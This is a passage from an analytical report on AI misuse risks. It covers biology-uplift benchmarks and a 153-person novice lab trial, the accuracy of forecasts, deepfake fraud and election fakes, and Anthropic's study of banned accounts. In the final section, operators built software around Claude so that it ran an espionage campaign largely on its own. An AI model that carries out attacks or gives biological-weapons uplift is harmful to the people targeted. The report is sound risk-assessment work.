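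The test is hard to pass by guessing. In the multiple-choice version, each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Someone who tossed a coin for every statement would get at most one question in 16 right.

Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even though SecureBio gave them questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist, but SecureBio found this out only about a year later.

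Each correct answer on the test reflects a consensus among a few specialists, and SecureBio thinks the models did well because their training data contain so much of this shared opinion. The scores therefore don't mean that o3 is twice as good a virologist as the experts. The test also leaves out the most hazardous material. Developers still use it, with similar caveats. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places its model among the highest scorers, but describes the test as measuring knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

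Shortly before SecureBio published its results, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME. Respondents predicted when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT, as the institute describes in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median respondent expected this after 2030, according to the survey paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. By April 2025, the institute and SecureBio had found that o3 could already match a top team.

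The respondents were wrong about the present as well as the future. When they answered, a model that could outscore the median virologist on the VCT had been on sale for months, but nobody had published its score. Justen's *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* later reported that the best model's score on the test's text-only questions rose more than fourfold between November 2022 and April 2025. Respondents probably judged the test's difficulty by how hard it was for people.

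### Did the risk really rise fivefold?

The institute also asked experts to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the VCT. After o3 matched that team, TIME reported in a headline that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely.

That inference is shaky because an expert who expects AI to reach a given level on a test only after 2030 will probably imagine a very advanced system when asked to suppose that it has. If a model from early 2025 reaches that level, the expert could reasonably conclude that the test is a weaker sign of danger than they had thought.

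A second survey suggests that forecasters did not adopt the higher figure. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the same institute questioned 77 forecasters, in August 2025 at the earliest. They too estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, but their question counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion as well as those that killed 100,000 people. Their median was again 0.3%, although o3 had met the condition for the 1.5% estimate months earlier. The two groups were not the same, and some respondents may have expected safeguards to offset the danger. Even so, if forecasters had believed the risk had risen fivefold, their median should have been at least somewhat higher.

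In the first survey, the experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. This is slightly lower than the 1.5% for a good score on a written test, even though helping non-experts make the virus is a much more direct threat. Medians from 46 people can easily differ by that much by chance, but the similar figures suggest that many experts assumed a model that could answer the test questions could also help a novice complete the lab work.

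### The 153-person trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption in a real laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the filters that companies use to stop dangerous biology requests.

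For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The preregistered main measure was the share of participants who completed the three core tasks.

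Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to measure the effect of AI precisely. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time. The trial is therefore strong evidence against a very large benefit but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

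The other results lean towards a modest benefit from AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference, although people who keep attending may differ from those who drop out. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

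Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the main result was known, so the estimate is better treated as a hypothesis to test in the next trial than as a finding of uplift.

### How well did forecasters predict the trial?

Before the trial's main result was known, the 77 forecasters in the second survey predicted what share of novices would complete the core tasks. The table gives their median forecasts.

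| Group | Internet only | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups | Not reported |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The forecasters were clearly too high for the group with AI. Four successes in 77 give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 13%, far below the 27% they predicted. Their 12% for the internet group is much easier to defend, because the interval there runs from about 2% to 15%. Nor does the trial refute their view of AI's relative benefit:

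27% / 12% = 2.25

This is within the trial's range of 0.24 to 2.62, so the true benefit could be as large as they thought. They mainly overestimated how many novices would finish at all.

Virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because laboratory work had long been routine for them. But their medians imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, which is almost exactly what the pooled analysis suggests for the core tasks. The superforecasters' medians imply a factor of two. Virologists may therefore have been better than superforecasters at judging how much AI would help, though they were worse at judging how hard the work was. These ratios of medians are only a rough guide to what any individual believed.

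The differences between the groups are also uncertain. None of Parry and colleagues' comparisons reached the usual level of statistical significance, although the order of the three groups stayed the same in more than 75% of their simulated resamples. Another reason for caution is that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate in an earlier tournament, based on 38 questions about the years to mid-2025 in Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

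Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which is a sensible change given that the trial's result was surprising but imprecise.

### How much would a positive result have mattered?

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, worked out what a trial like this could imply for the yearly risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group. Righetti, who later co-authored the trial, multiplied five quantities for each type of person:

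yearly risk = number of people × share able to make a virus × share who would avoid being stopped × share who would try in a given year × chance that the attack becomes an epidemic

Righetti assumed that AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and that it also helped attackers plan. Under these assumptions, the estimated yearly risk rose from 0.15% to 1.0%, with a 90% range from 0.15% to about 13%. Eleven reviewers, some of them superforecasters, gave a median rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

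Based on the trial's counts, AI's estimated effect is between about −10 and +7 percentage points, so a 10-point gain from mid-2025 models looks unlikely, at least for people like the participants. Such a gain seems even less likely for making influenza virus from start to finish, which is presumably harder than the trial's simplified tasks.

Forecasters in the second survey also estimated how a gain in skill would change the risk, and got a smaller effect. Asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they put the yearly risk of a large outbreak at 0.7%, about double their usual estimate. Righetti estimated that a smaller gain in skill would multiply the risk by nearly seven. The two estimates cover different events, because the survey also counted laboratory accidents and Righetti's scenario included help with planning. But there are so few past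 attacks to learn from that even people who agreed on the result of a trial could disagree widely about the danger.

### Gains on paper and gains in the laboratory

The earliest uplift studies tested only planning. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a 2023 study in which three small groups of students with no scientific training used AI models to plan a biological attack. The study had no comparison group, so it could not measure how much the models helped. The research institute RAND then randomly assigned 45 people with varying expertise to plan an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. The plans made with AI did not score significantly higher.

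Later studies with better models found large gains in written and computer-based work. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had no more than 30 minutes per question.

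The study was less broad than the number of problems suggests. Ten people did all the written tests, switching between tasks with and without AI, and the other 47 mostly did one programming task each. A few participants also found some of the questions posted online. Still, these weaknesses can't easily explain a fourfold gain.

This study and the laboratory trial both used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, among other models, so better AI cannot explain why this study found a gain of about four times and the trial found an uncertain gain of about 1.4 times. The two numbers are not strictly comparable because the participants and measures differed. The most obvious difference is that participants in this study submitted answers, while those in the trial had to submit living cells and working samples.

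Experts also plan biological work better with AI. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a planning exercise with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully workable. There appears to be no published trial of whether AI helps experts in a laboratory, even though experts need the least help to become dangerous.

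### Why a good answer may not be enough

An expert wrote each VCT question, using the right technical terms and including the relevant details. A novice whose experiment fails has to notice the failure, describe it and judge whether the AI's reply makes sense. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to do this. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that even on tasks without laboratory work, AI models often scored higher alone than novices did with the models' help.

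The trial's records support this explanation. Forty percent of the participants with AI never uploaded an image to a model, and those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

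Laboratory work also involves many steps, and a failure at any one of them can ruin the result. Suppose a project runs into five problems as hard as those on the VCT, and the person must solve each one at the first attempt. If the chance of solving each problem equals the test score, the chance of finishing is:

average virologist: 0.221⁵ = 0.05%

o3: 0.438⁵ = 1.6%

a model that scores 80%: 0.80⁵ = 33%

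In this example, doubling the score from 22% to 44% makes success about 30 times as likely, but a trial with 77 people would still expect only about one to finish. A further rise to 80% would let a third of them finish. The actual numbers would differ because real novices can try again after a mistake, and can fail through poor technique even with perfect advice. Still, the example shows how test scores could climb for years with little visible effect in the laboratory before results there change rapidly.

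Researchers disagree about how much of the obstacle is manual skill. The failure of the cult Aum Shinrikyo suggested that hands-on experience mattered a great deal. Jia, Bostock, Mak and several SecureBio colleagues argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that inexperience is a poor safeguard. The trial supports their view in one respect, because more than half of the novices without AI managed cell culture, which the trial's designers had expected to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. The low success rate on the three core tasks together is evidence against it.

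### Does the 2025 result still hold?

The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and some of the trial's failures came from the models' mistakes. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the mid-2025 models had often given incorrect advice, including recommending the wrong materials and method. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

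This makes the trial less reassuring than it seemed. A more knowledgeable model would make little difference if novices failed only because they lacked manual skill, but if many failed because a model's advice misled them, a newer model might help more of them finish. Better advice may not lead to more successes, however, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models.

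In other respects the trial made things easier for the participants than they would be for an attacker. They had an equipped laboratory, a stock of materials, and models without filters, and they did not need to hide. They also did the tasks separately, without having to combine them into one project. But an attacker might have more time and motivation than a paid volunteer, so the trial could overstate or understate what a real attacker could do.

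Test developers are trying to make their tests more like practical work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw data from routine experiments, because tests built on figures from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. Such a test could reveal the kind of bad advice that misled novices in 2025, but it doesn't include novices.

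Forecasters expect slow progress. After learning the trial's result, they predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat with 2026 models and 11% in a repeat in 2030. Half of the answers for 2026 fell between 6% and 7.5%. That range is surprisingly narrow, because even if the true rate were exactly 7%, chance alone could put the result of a 77-person group anywhere from about 3% to 13%. The forecasters had already overestimated the effect of AI once, and they may now be relying too heavily on a single trial of old models.

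### Scoring a timeline from 2025

*AI and Biological Risk*, a forecast published online in 2025, gave dates for four levels of help that AI could provide. The dates are the author's median estimates, so each level had roughly an even chance of arriving after its date. The table scores the dates on the public evidence as of early December 2026.

| AI can help ... | Predicted date | Evidence | Result |
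|---|---|---|---|
| Experts acquire and use biological weapons | Already true in 2025 | Experts made better plans with AI in 2026, but none was fully workable | Partly supported, on paper |
| Novices acquire and use biological weapons | Late 2025 | Large gains on written tests, but no significant gain on the core laboratory tasks | Undecided |
| Experts develop novel biological weapons | Late 2026 | Tests of research skills, but no published laboratory trial with experts | Open |
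| Novices develop novel biological weapons | Early 2028 | None yet | Open |

None of the four predictions is clearly right or wrong, mostly because "can help" does not specify how much help or at which stage of the work. If a large gain on written tests is enough, AI could help novices by mid-2025, a few months ahead of the forecast. If novices must succeed more often in a laboratory, models from mid-2025 had not been shown to provide that help, and there is no comparable trial of models from late 2025. If the standard is an actual attack, there is no publicly known case.

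The prediction for late 2026 is nearly due. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of tests that are closer to original research than the VCT is. In one, GPT-6.2 had to predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics. In another, it carried out a laboratory workflow on harmless organisms in simulation. High scores would show that a model has some of the skills that novel research requires, but they would not show whether the prediction is correct, because the tests do not measure uplift.

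## Did AI-enabled fraud and fakery arrive in the order experts expected?

The experts' order was only partly right. At a London workshop in 2019, they ranked audio and video impersonation as the most worrying AI crime, and criminals have since used it to steal as much as $25.6 million from one company. They also put the use of driverless cars as weapons in the top group, but nobody has publicly reported such an attack. Political fakes appeared early and in many countries, but researchers who studied elections in 2024 found no clear sign that fakes had changed a result.

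Fraud is better documented than most of the threats discussed so far, because victims report it to the police and know what they lost. However, they often don't know whether the criminals used AI.

### How the London ranking worked

The Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London held the two-day workshop in February 2019. The 31 participants came from universities, companies, police forces and government, and they looked up to 15 years ahead. Six mixed groups rated possible AI crimes on four scales:

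- *Harm* to victims or to society.
- *Criminal profit*, which covered any criminal aim, including terror, as well as money.
- *Achievability*, meaning how ready and available the technology was and how hard the crime would be to carry out.
- *Difficulty of defeat*, meaning how hard it would be to prevent or detect the crime, or make it unprofitable.

For each scale, a group placed the crimes on a grid of seven columns, scored from −3 to +3. The middle column had room for four crimes and the outermost columns for one each. A group could therefore rate one crime as more achievable than another, but it could not record that all of them were close or that all of them were far off. The organisers averaged the groups' scores, standardised them and combined them:

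severity = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit)

The first sum represents how likely criminals are to succeed, and the second represents how much damage they would do. A crime with +1.5 on the first and −0.5 on the second gets an overall score of −0.5, so an easy but trivial crime cannot rank at the top.

A ranking of concern does not predict when crimes will appear. Harm and profit have little to do with timing, and the groups rated harm as if the crime had already succeeded. The 15-year period also runs until early 2034, so crimes that have not yet appeared could still do so within it. But if the participants had a good sense of what was coming, more of their top-ranked crimes than their low-ranked ones should have appeared by now.

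### The ranking against the record

The organisers reported ratings for 18 crimes but described 20. The table sorts those 20 by the public evidence up to late 2026.

| Group in 2019 | Clearly in use | Partial or small-scale evidence | No publicly known case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top (6) | Audio and video impersonation; tailored phishing; AI-written fake news | Large-scale blackmail | Driverless vehicles as weapons; major disruption of AI-controlled systems |
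| Middle (8) | Fraudulent "AI" products; tricking face recognition; learning-based cyberattacks | Data poisoning; autonomous attack drones | Criminal use of military robots; using AI to crash markets; using AI to lock people out of online services |
| Bottom (6) | Exploiting biased algorithms; AI-written fake reviews | AI-assisted stalking; forgery of art or music | Burglar robots; hiding evidence from police AI |

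Criminals clearly use three of the six top-ranked crimes, three of the eight in the middle and two of the six at the bottom. If partial cases count, the shares are 67%, 63% and 67%. Some of these classifications are debatable, and changing one would shift a group's share by 13 to 17 percentage points. Even so, the ranking evidently did little to separate crimes that appeared from crimes that did not. It was better at identifying serious crimes, since impersonation and phishing have cost victims far more than fake reviews are likely to have done.

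Tailored phishing was a fairly safe choice after ZeroFox's 2016 test, and attackers were using AI for it by January 2024. The evidence on blackmail is thinner. Participants imagined criminals searching huge sets of personal data for secrets, or faking the evidence. In December 2024 a legislator asked the Hong Kong Government about blackmailers who had reportedly sent many lawmakers in Hong Kong and Macau sexual pictures, apparently faked with AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,764 extortion complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center that mention AI, with losses of only $2.9 million.

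Participants rated attacks with driverless vehicles as highly achievable and harmful, though easy to stop with ordinary barriers. They reasoned that terrorists would no longer need to recruit drivers. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but no such attacks have followed. The participants knew that an attacker would have to override the cars' safety systems, and the ease of ordinary vehicle attacks may have influenced their rating. Ordinary vehicle attacks have continued. On 1 January 2025, a man drove a pickup truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people.

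Participants most clearly underestimated a threat in the middle group, learning-based cyberattacks. They thought these attacks would be harmful and profitable but were less sure that criminals could carry them out. By 2026 a single activist could use AI agents to attack 42 organisations. Participants expected crimes involving face recognition to be fairly small. In the first case that Hong Kong's police solved, which fits that expectation, a gang used face-swapping software to take out online loans worth HK$200,000 (about US$26,000).

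The list also had no entry for sexual fakes, which were already the most common kind. In September 2019, the company Deeptrace reported that 96% of the deepfake videos it found online were pornography made without the subject's consent. According to TRM Labs, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, counted more than 3,500 new AI-generated images of child sexual abuse on one dark-web forum by July 2024. The participants tended to rate crimes that severely harm one person at a time lower, which may be why nobody added such a crime to the list.

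### From cloned voices to fake meetings

Impersonation had passed its first milestone by 2017, when the Canadian start-up Lyrebird published computer-generated imitations of Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's voices. The first confirmed theft followed about two years later, within months of the London workshop. The table lists the main early cases with known sums.

| When | What the criminals faked | Sum |
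|---|---|---|
| 2019 | An executive's voice on the telephone | US$243,000 |
| September 2022 to July 2023 | Faces in online loan applications, Hong Kong | HK$200,000 |
| January 2024 | A video meeting with a finance chief and colleagues, Hong Kong | HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) |
| May 2024 | A finance chief in a video meeting of nearly 30 minutes, Hong Kong | Nearly HK$4 million |
| January to September 2025 | An acquaintance of the victim, Hong Kong | HK$145 million |

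The 2024 meeting became the best-known deepfake fraud. A finance employee received a phishing email, supposedly from the company's finance chief in Britain, inviting him to a video conference about confidential transactions. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) quotes the police as saying that everyone else on the call was a fake, made from video and audio that the criminals had found on YouTube. The employee had been suspicious, but the meeting reassured him, and he sent the money in 15 transfers. Fortune (2024) names the victim as the engineering firm Arup. According to the South China Morning Post, the police had not seen this kind of fake video conference in Hong Kong before.

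The technology used in the Hong Kong theft was less advanced than most accounts suggested. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, explains that the criminals had prerecorded the whole meeting. The fake finance chief gave his instructions and ended the call on a pretext, and the criminals sent further instructions by instant message. Asking him a question he had to answer might have exposed the fraud. The London participants had said in 2019 that scripted fakes were already possible and that interactive ones would follow, but the most famous theft five years later still used a scripted fake.

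Nobody seems to have published a trial comparing fraudsters who use cloned voices with those who don't, so the milestone of measured help has apparently not been met. In a 2025 listening experiment, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that people judged a cloned voice and the real one to belong to the same person about 80% of the time. Cloned voices therefore probably help criminals, but the listeners in the experiment weren't deciding whether to send money.

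Impersonation had become routine by 2025 or 2026. Tarre (2026), in *AI crime matures as jailbreak, malware & deepfakes grow*, reports the security company Trend Micro's finding that face-swapping and voice-cloning tools cost little or nothing, and that criminals can rent deepfake services and use them repeatedly. Because Trend Micro sells protection against such crime, its description of the outlook as "not apocalyptic" but "incremental" is more persuasive than an alarming one would be. At a security conference in August 2026, Eric Huber of TD Bank showed a program for scammers that suggests replies to victims and includes voice cloning, according to SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026).

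About two years passed between the first test and the first theft, and about six more before use became routine. The London participants had expected impersonators after money to find individuals easier targets than institutions. Individuals may still be easier to fool, but companies have more money to steal. In the FBI's data for 2025, 135 businesses and other victims of fake business emails or calls mentioned AI, and they lost $30.3 million, an average of about $224,000. Calls that imitated a relative in distress cost victims a little over $5 million.

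### How much does AI-enabled fraud cost?

The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million. These made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses. Criminals running these scams use AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once, or to make videos of celebrities recommending a fake investment. The London list had no separate entry for investment scams.

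The FBI adds the label "AI-related" to complaints it has already sorted by type of crime. It told The Register, whose report Shadow AI Watch quotes, that it bases the label on complainants' statements and the keywords they use. A victim who received a well-written email can't tell whether a chatbot wrote it, and the FBI says many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI was involved. Only 0.5% of complaints about business email fraud mention AI, which is implausibly low given how easily a chatbot can write such messages. Complaints can also overstate AI's role, because someone who put savings into a fake "AI trading" site might mention AI even if the criminals built the site by hand.

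The bureau did not use the label before 2025, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Maras writes in *AI crime* that countries do not share definitions or categories for such offences, and that "we don't really know" how common they are.

Surveys can catch victims who never complain. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) reports on a representative sample of 5,173 American adults. Six percent said scammers had taken money from them in 2025, which implies total losses of about $68 billion, and victims reported only 13% of scams to the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement. Respondents thought AI or a deepfake had played a part in 12% of the scams. If those scams cost as much on average as the rest, they took:

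0.12 × $68 billion = $8.2 billion

That is nine times the FBI's figure, though it also depends on victims' guesses.

| Source | How it reaches its figure | AI-enabled fraud |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Complaints that mention AI, 2025 | $0.9 billion |
| Consumer Federation of America | The FBI figure scaled up for unreported cases, 2025 | $6.3 billion |
| Calculation from Gallup's survey | Victims' belief that AI was involved, at average cost, 2025 | About $8 billion |
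| CaraComp | Headline figure, October 2026 | $40 billion |

The federation's $6.3 billion figure, which comes from beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), is not independent evidence. It equals the FBI's $893 million multiplied by 7.1, the ratio of the federation's estimate for all online crime to the FBI's total. This method assumes that victims of AI fraud fail to report it at the same rate as victims of other online crime. Adding the $6.3 billion to the federation's total would count AI fraud twice, because the FBI total that the federation scaled up already includes the AI complaints.

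The $40 billion figure is the headline of *Deepfake Financial Fraud* (2026) by CaraComp, a company that sells face-recognition software. If it refers to yearly US losses, deepfakes would account for nearly 60% of all the scam losses in Gallup's survey. The figure matches a 2024 forecast by the consultancy Deloitte, which said generative AI could push US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. That forecast looks reasonable so far for fraud as a whole. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $20.9 billion in 2025, and would reach about $35 billion after two more years at the same growth rate. But the forecast has little support as an estimate of how much AI would add, because victims linked only 4.3% of the 2025 losses to AI.

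Other vendors' figures also look high when compared with other data. Truecaller's *AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks* (2026), from a company whose app identifies callers, reports that 24.8% of Americans lost money to scams in a year, four times Gallup's share. It also reports that 29.7% received a deepfake voice call, but most people cannot check whether a voice on the phone is synthetic. In Hong Kong, the legislator who prompted the government's answer of June 2024 had cited a study that found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams within a year, but the police had recorded three cases since the start of 2023. They also knew of 21 fake clips of officials and celebrities, but nobody had reported losing money to them.

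A few cases can still noticeably raise a city's total fraud losses. Lo (2024) reports that Hong Kong's online fraud cases rose by less than 1% in the first five months of 2024, while losses rose by 37%, or about HK$590 million. The two fake video meetings account for about a third of that increase. The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings* reports that the largest fraud of the first nine months of 2025 also involved deepfakes. Yet total fraud fell that year, by 2.9% in cases and 11.3% in losses, according to *Scam Situation in Hong Kong* from ADCC, the police's anti-fraud centre. So far, deepfake fraud in Hong Kong has been rare but occasionally enormous, so a forecast of many cases would have been wrong about the form it took.

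### Fakes and elections

AI-written fake news also made the London top six, partly because OpenAI announced GPT-2 during the workshop, on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI withheld the full version, citing the risk that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. The workshop participants took the announcement as a sign that such fakery was highly achievable.

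OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November 2019, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Withholding the model can explain only part of this, because two Brown University researchers had published their own full-size copy in August. Perhaps the text was not yet good enough to save propagandists much work. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations that used its newer models, none of which seemed to have gained much of an audience. The misuse people feared in 2019 came about five years later and had little visible effect.

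Expectations for 2024 were even higher. That January, experts in the World Economic Forum's annual survey ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top global risk for the next two years, partly because so many countries were about to hold elections. Thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary, which Biden won. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found 16 AI fakes that spread widely during the British general election and 11 during the European and French elections. They found no evidence that the fakes had affected the results.

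Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections that the magazine *Wired* had collected. Half were not meant to deceive; some campaigns, for example, used AI to translate speeches or improve their materials. They judged that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta said AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation fact-checkers identified on its platforms around that year's major elections, though Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure.

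Two cases come closer to what people feared. In September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a fake recording circulated of a liberal party leader who seemed to be discussing how to rig the vote. His party lost by five percentage points, and nobody knows how many votes the recording changed. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election and included the improper use of AI among its reasons. The intelligence files behind the decision mostly described coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers, which do not need deepfakes.

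Later evidence is consistent with this but not conclusive. In October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from Ireland's presidential election a few days before the vote, and she won with about 63%. The effect of a fake is harder to judge in a close race, where a shift of half a percentage point could decide the result. A poll of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of about three points, would not detect a shift that small. The studies can rule out large and frequent effects, but not a small one that decides a close race.

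Political fakes therefore reached real use on time, and probably routine use as well. The prediction about their consequences failed, at least for 2024. Swinging an election requires changing thousands of votes while competing with everything else voters see, whereas a fraudster needs to fool only one person with access to a bank account.

### TRM Labs on fraud and money laundering

TRM Labs rated fraud as emerging in February 2025, citing scam groups with links to a seller of deepfake services and phone calls in 2024 that imitated company heads. The rating was correct but hardly a prediction, since criminals had already been cloning voices for six years. TRM Labs also said that a mature stage, in which AI does most of the work, was probably "not far off", which is a better test. Twenty-one months later, fraud has not reached that stage. Huber stressed that the scammers' tools help a person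 choose the most effective reply rather than run the scam themselves. The FBI describes the large cryptocurrency scams as the work of organised groups that force trafficked people to run them.

TRM Labs had seen little use of AI in money laundering, which it placed on the horizon. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9* of October 2025, an answer to a legislator, broadly supports this. Police arrested 4,906 people for fraud and money laundering in the first eight months of that year, and about 70% were "stooges" who had let criminals use their bank accounts. If launderers had switched to AI, they would presumably need fewer stooges.

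The horizon label fits one part of laundering less well. TRM Labs expected AI to take over creating false identities and opening accounts, but criminals had already begun using it to create false identities before TRM Labs published. TRM Labs cites a November 2024 US Treasury alert about a rise in reports of suspected deepfakes aimed at financial institutions. By 2026, SmarterArticles reports, Nigerian fraud rings were beating banks' identity checks with a kit called ProKYC, which forges pictures of a customer holding an identity document and adds false location data, so that a photograph taken in Nigeria appears to come from Sydney. This change would largely not show up in Hong Kong's arrest figures, because police can arrest someone who lends out an account, but an account opened with an invented identity has no such person behind it.

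## Why do threats skip stages, stall or go unnoticed?

A maturity taxonomy works best if threats move up one stage at a time and somebody notices each move, but many threats have not followed this pattern. In 2025 an AI agent did most of the work in a spying campaign, while malware that carries its own language model, which sounds like a smaller step, remained theoretical. Mass-casualty biological terrorism has stalled for decades, and nobody knows how much fraud involves AI.

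Five explanations cover most of these cases:

- A general-purpose model can supply several missing abilities at once.
- Attackers have little reason to change methods that still work.
- The hardest step of an attack may be one that nobody measures.
- Defenders act on the warning.
- Attackers may use a new method without leaving a visible trace.

### One model, many abilities

A gang that wanted to break into a foreign company used to need someone to write malware, someone who understood the company's network and someone who could write a convincing email in the victim's language. A new tool usually met one of these needs, but a language model can help with all of them, so a gang may gain several abilities in the same week. A list that tracks each technique separately won't show the change, because none of the techniques is new.

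Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts has the best data on this. Guru and colleagues matched each account's actions to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques. They recorded 13,873 actions, which covered 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics (an attacker's aims, such as getting in or stealing data). The median account had used Claude for 16 techniques. The researchers write that five years earlier, that range might have pointed to an experienced, well-funded group.

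They also gave each account a risk score out of 100. The person's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection counted for up to 35 points, how much the model could help for up to 35, and the actual or possible harm for up to 30. Technical skill and the number of techniques, which investigators often use to judge an attacker, were poor guides to this score. Skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the whole score. Squaring these correlations shows that each factor accounts for only 7% or 8% of the variation. Moving between computers in a victim's network was a better sign of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude to do this averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

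The espionage campaign GTG-1002 scored the full 100 points with 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts used. Its operators had built software around Claude that let it link the stages of an attack, decide where to go next and act without waiting for instructions. ATT&CK had no category for any of these behaviours, so a defender who used it to classify the campaign's actions would have seen a fairly ordinary intruder. In June 2026 Anthropic was discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK could cover such behaviour.

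The claim that attackers become dangerous by linking stages together rests mainly on this one campaign. The score also doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Guru and colleagues add the three parts instead of multiplying them, so that an account with working malware but no known victim can still score highly. Their data therefore show that attackers ask for help with many things, but not how often the help works.

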